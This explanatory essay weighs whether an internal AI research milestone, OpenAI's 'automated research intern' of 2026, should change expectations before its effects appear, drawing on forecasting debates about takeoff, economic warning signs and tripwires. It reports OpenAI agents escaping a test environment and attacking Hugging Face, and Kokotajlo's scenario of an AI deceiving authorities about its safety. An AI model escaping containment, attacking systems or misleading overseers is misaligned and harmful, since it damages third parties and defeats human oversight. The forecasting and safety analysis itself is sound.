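# Should an internal AI research milestone change expectations before its effects are visible?

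## What has to be decided, and the background it needs

An internal technical milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a research result or capability that a developer reaches in its own laboratories, whether or not the public can see or use it. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced such a milestone, saying it now had an "automated research intern". People whose plans depend on the pace of AI, such as an official drafting a five-year labour programme, then had to decide whether to change those plans at once or treat the news as another step with consequences nobody yet knew.

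OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern narrowly, as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this goal in autumn 2025 and judged by its own measurements that it had met it on time. People still set the research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

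No economic statistic moved that day. It was the Sunday of the US Labor Day weekend, and official figures for jobs and output come out monthly or quarterly anyway. We can learn very little from the lack of movement, because we would have seen the same thing whether the intern mattered a great deal or not at all.

### Three dates

Three dates matter for any such milestone: when the laboratory has the capability, when outsiders learn of it, and when it affects the world. For the intern, only the second date is known exactly. OpenAI's figures on task success end in July and its figures on usage end in mid-August, so the intern was probably working some weeks before the announcement. Its effect on the world may never have an exact date, because if it helps build a later model, its influence will come through that model.

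Outsiders often learn of internal research milestones late and incompletely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concedes in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most frontier research happens inside the companies, which makes the rate of progress hard for anyone else to judge. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in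 October 2026* (2026), published the same day.

The wait for an effect on ordinary life can be longer still. The Turing test, in its popular form, checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. People had talked about that milestone for decades, but according to OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), "not much about the world changed" when it came. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* gives reasons to expect a similar delay even if progress inside the laboratories becomes very fast. Firms have to redesign how they work, governments have to build expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust the systems.

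A milestone's lead time is the interval between the milestone and the first large real-world impact it made possible. Planners can use only the part that remains after they learn of the milestone. If the lead time is eighteen months and outsiders learn of the milestone after four, they have fourteen months to act. The remaining time can also be negative, because the impact can come before outsiders learn of the milestone. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, before anyone had explained to that company what the agents could do.

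### What makes a milestone a critical event

A critical event is one after which a reasonable forecaster should expect large consequences markedly sooner, and should act before they appear. A milestone has to pass three tests to qualify:

- It makes large consequences more probable, or brings them nearer.
- It comes early enough to act on.
- People can recognise it when it happens, and not only in hindsight.

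The hardest thing to establish is usually whether a milestone makes large consequences more probable. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to transform the economy within three years and another within thirty, and both expected a capable research assistant by late 2026. Its arrival, however impressive, is no reason to favor one forecast over the other. A milestone should change a forecast only to the extent that it was more probable on one view than on the other, and the ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. According to OpenAI, the Turing test was a famous milestone but a poor guide to when daily life would change.

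How early a warning must come depends on the action it is meant to prompt. A company can tighten the security of its servers in weeks, while a legislature may need years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it, so the same milestone can come in time for the company but too late for the legislature. Some writers on AI risk also describe a point of no return, after which people can no longer much change how the arrival of advanced AI goes. A warning after that point comes too late to make much difference, even if the largest effects are still years away.

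The intern milestone is easy to recognise in some ways but not others. It has a public date and a written definition, which is more than most internal results have. But OpenAI chose the definition, kept the measurements and declared the result, and the phrase "well-defined research tasks" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A milestone that nobody can recognise in time may still alter history, but forecasters can't use it to revise their expectations.

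### How developers build a model, and why the best ones stay inside for a while

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It starts as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. In pre-training, the developer tunes those values until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing and code. This gives the model broad knowledge, but it is not yet very reliable at completing tasks. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely.

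Staff evaluate the model during and after training. They measure it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and look for dangerous abilities. They also check it against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a developer or regulator defines in advance and that are meant to trigger stated measures when a model crosses them. Meanwhile, the company's own researchers can use the model. The company releases it to customers last, often in stages.

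New ideas enter this process through research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of research as choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. OpenAI's account of its own work adds the engineering, in which researchers write the tests used to judge an improvement, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combine the successful ideas in one core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

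Internal models are ahead of released ones because researchers can use a model that is unfinished, expensive to run or not yet safe enough for the public, and because developers have commercial reasons to keep their newest methods to themselves. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of autumn 2026, is an example. OpenAI was running reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August. On 7 August it confined Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber-attack abilities. Customers began to get access in the first days of September, at least four weeks after the experiments.

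Four weeks can make a real difference when progress is quick. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only if unreleased models are counted. Someone who follows only released products therefore sees an earlier stage of the laboratory's progress.

### Two ways to put a number on ability

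An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR popularized the measure. Evaluators estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, have the model try the same tasks, and find the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It does not mean that the model can run unattended for four hours or be trusted with every shorter task. The 80% horizon is always shorter. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues put it at one hour and ten minutes for the most advanced model of the time.

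The measure's main weakness is that a computer has to be able to mark the tasks in such tests, and real research is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that horizons there are far shorter than the benchmark charts imply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) raise a different problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where they write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

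A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. An index built from many benchmarks can track progress for longer. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, and Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own versions. Forecasters are mostly interested in the slope, measured in points a year. If the best score used to rise by ten points a year and now rises by twenty, the pace of progress on this scale has doubled. The index does not measure whether a twenty-point gain is twice as useful as a ten-point gain.

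### Automation is not acceleration

Automation of AI research is the share of the work of building AI systems that AI systems do themselves. Acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is than in an earlier period. News reports often treat the two as the same, which causes a lot of confusion about the autumn of 2026.

Suppose a research team's programmers can prepare two new ideas a week, but its computer chips can test only one. An AI system then takes over 90% of the coding, and the team prepares twenty ideas a week. Its code output has risen tenfold, but the pace of research hasn't changed because the chips can still test only one idea a week.

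If the steps of a single project follow one another, faster coding saves some time, but the project speeds up by less than the coding does. Suppose a project takes ten days, two for coding and eight for testing. Coding ten times faster cuts the total to 8.2 days, which makes the project 10 / 8.2, or about 1.22, times faster. In general, if a step takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at 0.2, even instantaneous coding would make the project only 1.25 times faster.

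The example leaves out that, with twenty ideas to choose from, the team might pick a better one to test, making each week's test more valuable. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. So automation can ease a bottleneck without removing it. OpenAI still expects bottlenecks to matter. It writes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and that a shortage of computing power may increasingly limit progress.

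OpenAI's own figures show a roughly similar pattern. Its follow-up post of 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts the evidence into inputs, process and outputs. On the input side, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agent working time per researcher in October was eleven times its May level. On the output side, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 points a year in Epoch's estimate since late 2024. That is about 1.2 times as fast, far less than the elevenfold rise in agent working time. The comparison is rough, since the two indices differ and most of the year in question came before the surge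 in agent use.

Acceleration can also have causes other than automation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 study that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which a new training method had taught to work through a problem in steps before answering. Acceleration can also begin before automation is complete. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before that point in its argument.

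A third quantity, uplift, is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of a person or team on given work. The invented team had an uplift of ten on coding and an acceleration of one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to twelve times faster, while METR estimated the company's pace at about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

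### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which help more in turn. Some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to the next model and others only to a process that needs no human, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. So RSI in the loose sense is not new, but RSI in the strict sense had not happened by the time of OpenAI's announcement, since people still chose the goals and checked the results. Readers learn almost nothing from a headline that a company has "reached RSI" unless they know which sense the company means.

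An intelligence explosion is a period in which this feedback makes AI progress ever faster. RSI does not automatically cause one. Each generation could help build the next but contribute less than the one before, or the work could run into a slow step like the one that held up the invented team.

OpenAI's claim about its AI intern concerns automation. The company names a class of tasks that the system can do but gives no figure for the pace of research. The AI researcher planned for March 2028 would choose some of the research questions, which is one of the jobs people at OpenAI still do themselves. That would bring the company closer to recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense.

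## Whether to wait for economic evidence

An official who hears that a laboratory has an automated researcher could wait to act until output, productivity or employment starts to change. Waiting has some appeal because economic statistics are public and AI companies don't compile them. But it works only if the economy changes before anything irreversible happens, and early enough for people to respond.

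Most writers on this question have discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, and its "takeoff", which the research group AI Impacts describes as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. These are bigger events than a research milestone, but the same arguments apply to milestones, since anyone who waits for economic evidence has decided that a milestone is not enough to act on.

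### Waiting until everyone agrees

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AGI, argued that people who wait for clear signs before acting will wait too long, because the signs will never be clear enough. He began with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire.

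According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students working alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, and 75% reported it within four minutes. In groups of three, the first person took more than twenty seconds to notice. Only 12% of the groups had reported it after four minutes, and in five of the eight groups nobody ever did. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting smoke and acted independently, somebody would report it in about 98% of groups. In another version, one real student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, and only 10% of those students responded.

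Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person hides their worry to avoid looking foolish, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but it gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of AGI itself would create such common knowledge about AGI, because experts would dispute every earlier sign.

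He gave several reasons. Even the people closest to an invention misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Outsiders do worse because they don't know what the best-informed team knows, and the date of an invention depends on that knowledge. A striking result can also mean that the task was easy. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned a little about progress towards AGI and more about how well a machine could play chess without general ability. A sceptic can say of almost any milestone that the task was easy.

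Yudkowsky also thought that most long forecasts rested on no real model of progress, and he cited a survey of 352 AI researchers as evidence. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group was asked nearly the same question about every task, and its combined forecast was 44 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the first group had already been asked to date the automation of several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. That would explain some of the gap, but it would also mean that the order of the questions could move a forecast by decades.

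One reader compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on one. The expected number of rolls still to come is twenty before every roll, including the last. If AGI depends on a single insight that could come at any time, forecasts will stay the same until the end, and a milestone will provide very little evidence of how close AGI is. But if AGI depends on a series of steps, the expected wait gets shorter as researchers complete them. Automation of AI research looks more like a series of steps, since OpenAI can list the jobs its staff still do and check which ones its systems have taken over. Nobody knows, though, how hard the remaining jobs will be to automate.

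Katja Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of AI researchers, disputes much of this in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts that fear of embarrassment probably makes people too slow to react in groups, but she doubts that alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She also quotes an evacuation expert on a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. The expert says that diners who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. Grace suspects that when an alarm does empty a building, it is because it wakes people up, makes an unbearable noise, or is backed by an authority that requires everyone to leave.

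On her account, people usually become concerned about a danger gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person gets up to look, and the worry grows or fades from there. She gives the example of the ozone layer, where several countries banned ozone-destroying chemicals after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the scientific case in a 1976 report. A smaller number of worried people had presumably prompted that report. The rules on recombinant DNA research likewise began with a few scientists who were uneasy about some experiments, and other scientists opposed the rules to the end. There was no point in either case when everyone agreed to act.

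So Grace would advise people to read the evidence as it builds up, and to correct for the likelihood that they and everyone around them are biased towards calm. She would not tell them to act now simply because no alarm will come. Her advice is sensible, but it depends on the slow build-up of concern finishing in time, and she suspects that for AI it will finish too late.

Grace's best point for anyone watching research milestones is that people build fire alarms by choosing a level of smoke in advance, installing a detector and telling the occupants what to do when it rings. She proposes doing the same for AI by picking measurable benchmarks before anyone has a stake in the answer and getting respected bodies to agree on what to do when they are reached. The capability thresholds that developers now publish are attempts at this. Yudkowsky had already considered the idea and was unimpressed.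 He wrote that nobody had described such an alarm and shown convincingly how much time it would leave, or which work should start only when it rang.

### Waiting for growth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the main case for expecting economic warning signs in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. AI Impacts cites his definition as a way to make the idea of a slow takeoff precise. Older definitions gave only a duration, such as decades for slow and minutes to days for fast, and did not make clear when a takeoff had happened.

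The definition requires very fast growth. At 3% a year, output takes more than 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires about 9% a year, and doubling in four requires about 19%. If Christiano is right, several years of growth with no modern precedent will come before the most extreme changes, and few people could miss that growth.

He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the more capable one. He therefore expected large effects to come before overwhelming ones, probably by years.

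Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to steady progress. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans built cities and nuclear plants. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, so a slight change in something else could make usefulness jump. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve more steadily.

Responding to the essay in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. A small technical improvement can make a system useful enough to adopt. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, led directly to AlphaFold 2, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other methods. Even a very useful system may not noticeably increase economic growth. Yudkowsky points out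 that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would change little. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI can get around such obstacles, and then the end to come abruptly.

Christiano seems to have become less sure of his forecast. A comment in the online discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, raises the estimated chance that a one-year doubling comes first, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. The comment includes a simple model in which AI does the same work as people, so total output is human output plus AI output. The result then depends on how fast AI output grows.

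Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays constant at one unit. The economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then grows from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total was about one unit. The economy therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and the slower doubling serves as a warning.

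Suppose AI output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. If human output is 1 unit, the total goes from 1.125 units to 2.25 that year. Over the previous four years, AI added about 12% to the economy. With ordinary growth of 3% a year, total output rose by about 27% over those four years, which looks like a good boom but is far short of a doubling. According to the comment, a four-year doubling comes first only if AI output grows less than about threefold a year.

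This result matters for research milestones because anything that speeds up AI research is likely to make AI output grow faster, which moves the world from the first case towards the second. Economic evidence would then provide the least warning after the milestones that most deserve attention.

### Whether growth comes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo made a different objection to the growth test in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thought forecasters should care about the point of no return, which might come years before growth picks up.

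His argument starts from the fact that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities. Each would follow from its own set of capabilities after its own delay, so the two would coincide only if the capabilities and delays happened to match. Anyone who uses growth as a warning needs a reason to think that the two would coincide or that growth would come first.

Kokotajlo then gives reasons why growth might come second:

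- **Cost.** New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, whereas a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant adviser.
- **Time.** Raising growth means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Wars and political takeovers can be quicker: Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
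- **A lower bar.** An AI with harmful aims would not need to seize power openly. It might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that the critics were paranoid.
- **Secrecy.** Rival powers might keep their best systems to themselves, so the technology would exist without reaching the market.

He also describes a case in which a new AI system could raise growth but would need three years to spread through the economy. If AI research has sped up enough for a laboratory to build a better generation every six months, six more generations will exist by then. One of them could cause a point of no return long before the original system has visibly affected output.

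He cites European colonial history as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse this. World economic growth did not really take off until around 1850. On this reading, the people who lost most would have learned nothing from growth statistics until well after the decisive events.

The most effective reply addressed this part. A commenter looked at Britain instead of the world and used population as a rough guide to output. The British population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. An observer watching the leading countries would have seen something unusual well before 1850. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought. For AI, this suggests watching the leading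 companies and countries, since a world average can hide a change that has already begun.

Kokotajlo answered other objections in the essay itself. One is that growth is at least easy to measure. He replies that he prefers a vaguer measure of the right thing to a precise measure of the wrong one, and he agrees that the market value of AI companies would be a better measure than world output. Another is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to be catastrophic, so useful effects should show up first. He answers that growth would speed up only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%, and that by then it could probably do something dangerous too.

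Christiano was not persuaded. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. That is plausible for software sold over the internet, but much less so for anything that needs a factory or a licence. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the point of no return could also arrive with faster growth, or years after it. His argument gives no date, but it undermines the assumption that ordinary growth figures mean there is still time.

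### The case that adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take almost the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, whose large effects took decades to arrive.

AI affects the economy through three processes, each with its own speed. Developers improve the underlying models, firms build products on top of them, and people and organisations learn to use the products and rearrange their work. The last process is slow because it depends on habits, training, regulation and management, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Growth can even dip at first while firms pay for the reorganisation, as the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have noted of earlier general-purpose technologies.

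Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that laboratory results measure usefulness. A model can pass the bar exam and still be a poor lawyer, because practicing law is different from answering exam questions. In their view, a research milestone is evidence about the quality of the models but little help in predicting when the economy will change. Someone who revised an employment forecast on the day of OpenAI's announcement would have been reacting to the fastest stage of the process, although the timing of economic change depends on the slowest stage.

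Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that institutions will keep very capable AI from showing up quickly in economic output. They disagree about whether AI can do anything momentous without going through those institutions. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system could bypass them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change things in the world, and argue that people can limit AI's power even as its capability grows.

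The adoption argument doesn't fully cover research milestones, because an AI company can use a model in its own research without first persuading a hospital or a bank to adopt it. The users are the people who built the model, they work in software, and they can start months before any customer does. Slow adoption elsewhere would not slow the use of each model to help build the next, although a shortage of chips might.

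Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept at least part of this. Later in 2025, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and several colleagues. The two camps agreed that AGI in a strong sense would not behave like a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. So even people inclined to wait for adoption see a reason to monitor what happens inside laboratories.

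### No single day to wait for

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued early in 2026 that AI research is unlikely to become automated on a single day, so waiting for one decisive event inside a laboratory may not work. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he calls the automation of AI research probably the most important development in AI over the coming year. But he expects it to spread task by task, mostly out of public view, and thinks that in some sense it has already begun.

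Ball says that much of AI research is finding optimisations in complex software, designing and running training experiments, and building interfaces, and that a great deal of this is software engineering. AI models are already good at software engineering and are getting better. Each laboratory can therefore hand over one kind of task after another, with no particular handover marking the start. He expects the number of AI workers at each laboratory to grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

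Ball doubts that the public would notice even a large acceleration. To someone standing by a road, a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300 both just look extremely fast. AI already advances faster than most people can follow, so they might not notice if it advanced much faster still. Commentators would then say that automated research had been another empty promise. Ball allows that the change could instead be different in kind and impossible to miss, as if the car had taught itself to fly. He doesn't claim to know which will happen, and the answer depends partly on whether returns to research diminish.

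He assumes that research is largely software engineering and that laboratory staff are telling the truth about how much of their code AI writes. Both premises are open to challenge. Even if the staff are telling the truth, the first premise could mislead, because faster coding need not mean faster research.

Even when change is gradual, people can choose a threshold and recognise when it has been crossed. OpenAI's announcement of its research intern marked a threshold of this kind, and its date reflected where OpenAI had set that threshold more than any sudden change in the work. If Ball is right, forecasters will learn more from asking how fast the share of automated work is rising, and how that affects the pace of research, than from asking whether a company has "achieved" automated research.

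### What to do on hearing of a milestone

The recommendations differ partly because the views concern different consequences. For the official drafting a five-year labour programme, most of the effects that matter will come through employers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies fully. The official can keep the main schedule, track figures on how firms use AI, and check them more often after a research milestone. On Christiano's view, the official could also wait for unusual growth, though on the later odds there is a 40–50% chance that this warning won't come before output doubles in a single year.

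Kokotajlo's argument does apply to an official responsible for cyber security or for preventing a catastrophe, because AI may cause these harms without having customers or raising economic growth. Such an official should ask whether a milestone shows a dangerous capability or brings one closer, and should act on the answer even if the economy has not visibly changed.

Yudkowsky offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They should imagine that everyone else already shared their probability estimate and agreed on the right response. If they would then act without hesitation, they are waiting for others to agree rather than for more evidence. He thinks a new milestone should change little, because the reasons for acting were already good enough. Grace would have both officials write down in advance what they would do in response to each possible result, so that they notice if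 their standards slip when the result arrives. Ball advises policymakers to pay close attention over the coming year and to avoid theatrics.

Events in 2025 and 2026 favour some of these views over others, though not always by much. Economic growth is the least useful evidence. World output has grown far more slowly than 19% a year, but all of these writers would have expected that. Christiano expects growth that fast only a few years before the most extreme changes, and the others expect it later or not at all. If Christiano is right, ordinary growth is therefore a reason to doubt a one-year doubling of output in the very near future, but if Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky is right, we can infer almost nothing from it.

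The attack on Hugging Face is more informative, because OpenAI's agents did real harm that didn't depend on anyone adopting them first. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that effects on security can come before effects on growth. The attack was far from a point of no return, since people found the cause and contained it, and it arguably counts as one of the smaller failures that would occur in Christiano's kind of takeoff.

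Evidence from inside the laboratories is mixed. OpenAI's use of agents has surged, but so far its capabilities index is rising only modestly faster. This rough comparison fits what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, that a large change at one stage produces a small one at the next. But METR estimates that Anthropic's pace nearly doubled. If that is right, research sped up considerably at a time when economic statistics could not have shown it.

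Ball's expectation of a gradual and mostly hidden change has held up well so far. Anthropic wrote down its early-warning threshold in advance, much as Grace recommends, but METR's reviewers could still say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of argument over ambiguous warning signs.

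## Choosing which milestones to watch

Anyone who follows Grace's advice to decide in advance how to respond to a milestone must first choose one. AI companies publish results every week, and most have no bearing on a labour programme or the security of a power grid. If the choice is bad, a company can reach the milestone without the expected effects following, so people learn to ignore the next one, or the effects can appear before any company reaches the milestone.

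### What makes a milestone worth watching

A milestone should lie on the path to the consequence people fear or hope for. The online discussion *What achievements have people claimed will be warning signs* considered an earlier list of "canaries" for AI, which included self-driving cars and AI doctors. But a system could take over most AI research without being able to drive or examine a patient, so people who waited for those two achievements might get no warning.

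A milestone worth watching should also come early, but the further it is from the consequence, the more can go wrong in between, and the weaker it is as evidence that the consequence will follow. A system that fixes simple bugs, for example, is a real step towards automated research, but many steps remain after it.

A good milestone is hard to reach by a shortcut. Developers can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar problems, without making it much better at the work that the benchmark stands for. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in them. They add that test material has leaked into training data across widely used benchmarks. (Language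 models drafted most of the RAND text, and the human researchers directed and checked it.)

Finally, the people who have to act must be able to observe the milestone. A company can respond to something that only its own staff can see, but an official needs a published figure, an outside test or a law that makes the company report it.

### Mapping which abilities depend on others

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024; first published as a journal article in 2021) proposes a method for finding early milestones. The title refers to the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The method is based on the idea that abilities tend to arrive in sequence and that some of them unlock many others. For instance, neural networks with many layers helped bring unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

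The method has three steps, which follow once someone has named the event they want warning of:

1. Ask experts what stands in the way, and keep the questions within their expertise. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the road to human-level AI, but does know the limits of the methods they use every day. A psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation, turned around, becomes a milestone.
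2. Have the experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B, or, in a stricter version, that B is impossible without A. The experts argue over their differences and vote if they can't agree.
3. Pick the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that provide the only route to something important.

One of their examples is election manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns and ask what limits their influence. The campaigners might say that voters stop chatting as soon as they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that would make bots more convincing, and an advance that contributed to many of the others would be the canary.

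Their other illustration is high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities that economic work requires. Cremer had already asked 25 experts, in fields from computer science to neuroscience, what current methods lacked. She and Whittlestone mapped the answers and found three candidate canaries. The first was the ability to form abstract, clearly separated representations, which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning and memory. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. The third was the ability to reason about things nobody can see directly, such as another person's intentions.

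Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and offer the map only as an example. Its canaries are also hard to observe. Today's AI agents can write notes to themselves and read them later, and people could argue for a long time about whether this counts as flexible memory. The map also doesn't show how long each step will take, and they accept that one breakthrough could lead to the next very quickly. They would set a low bar for what counts as a canary, because watching a few irrelevant milestones does less harm than missing an important one. They also warn that a good map of what AI lacks could help developers decide what to build.

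The method should work better for AI research than for intelligence in general, because developers already know the steps of their own work. On a map of those steps, coding would have many outgoing arrows, since better code speeds up experiments, testing and the building of infrastructure. That would make it an early canary. Judging which ideas deserve scarce computing power would be a later and more informative canary, because it would be a bottleneck. A system that can't do this needs a person to choose the ideas before every round of experiments, however fast it completes the round.

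### Working back from the damage

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, starts from the harm and works back to the capability that would make it possible. He is interested in if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are missing. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a tripwire.

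He proposes five criteria for choosing one:

- There is a plausible account of how a widely released model with this capability would endanger society.
- The protections would be difficult. If they are quick and cheap, the developer should adopt them now and doesn't need a tripwire.
- The damage would be very high without them. He looks for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
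- The description is precise enough to guide the design of tests.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes more than it may seem to, because Karnofsky counts only the damage that remains after people respond. AI could be very useful for fraud, for example, but banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents, before losses became enormous.

Karnofsky selected six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber attacks, and one concerns persuasion. The sixth concerns AI research and can be met in either of two ways. Either AI can do "all (or the equivalent) of the tasks" of the main capability research teams at a top company for a similar total cost, or AI leads by any mechanism to a dramatic acceleration of progress compared with 2022–2024. Karnofsky chose AI research partly because it could be an early sign of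 AI that can do research in many other fields.

He pairs each tripwire with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, amateurs with access to a model would attempt laboratory work as difficult as making a weapon, but on a harmless organism, and would be compared with a group without access. This test would stand in for the ideal experiment, seeing whether amateurs with a model could make and release a weapon, which no one can run safely. For persuasion, experts would try to use AI to change votes more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing does.

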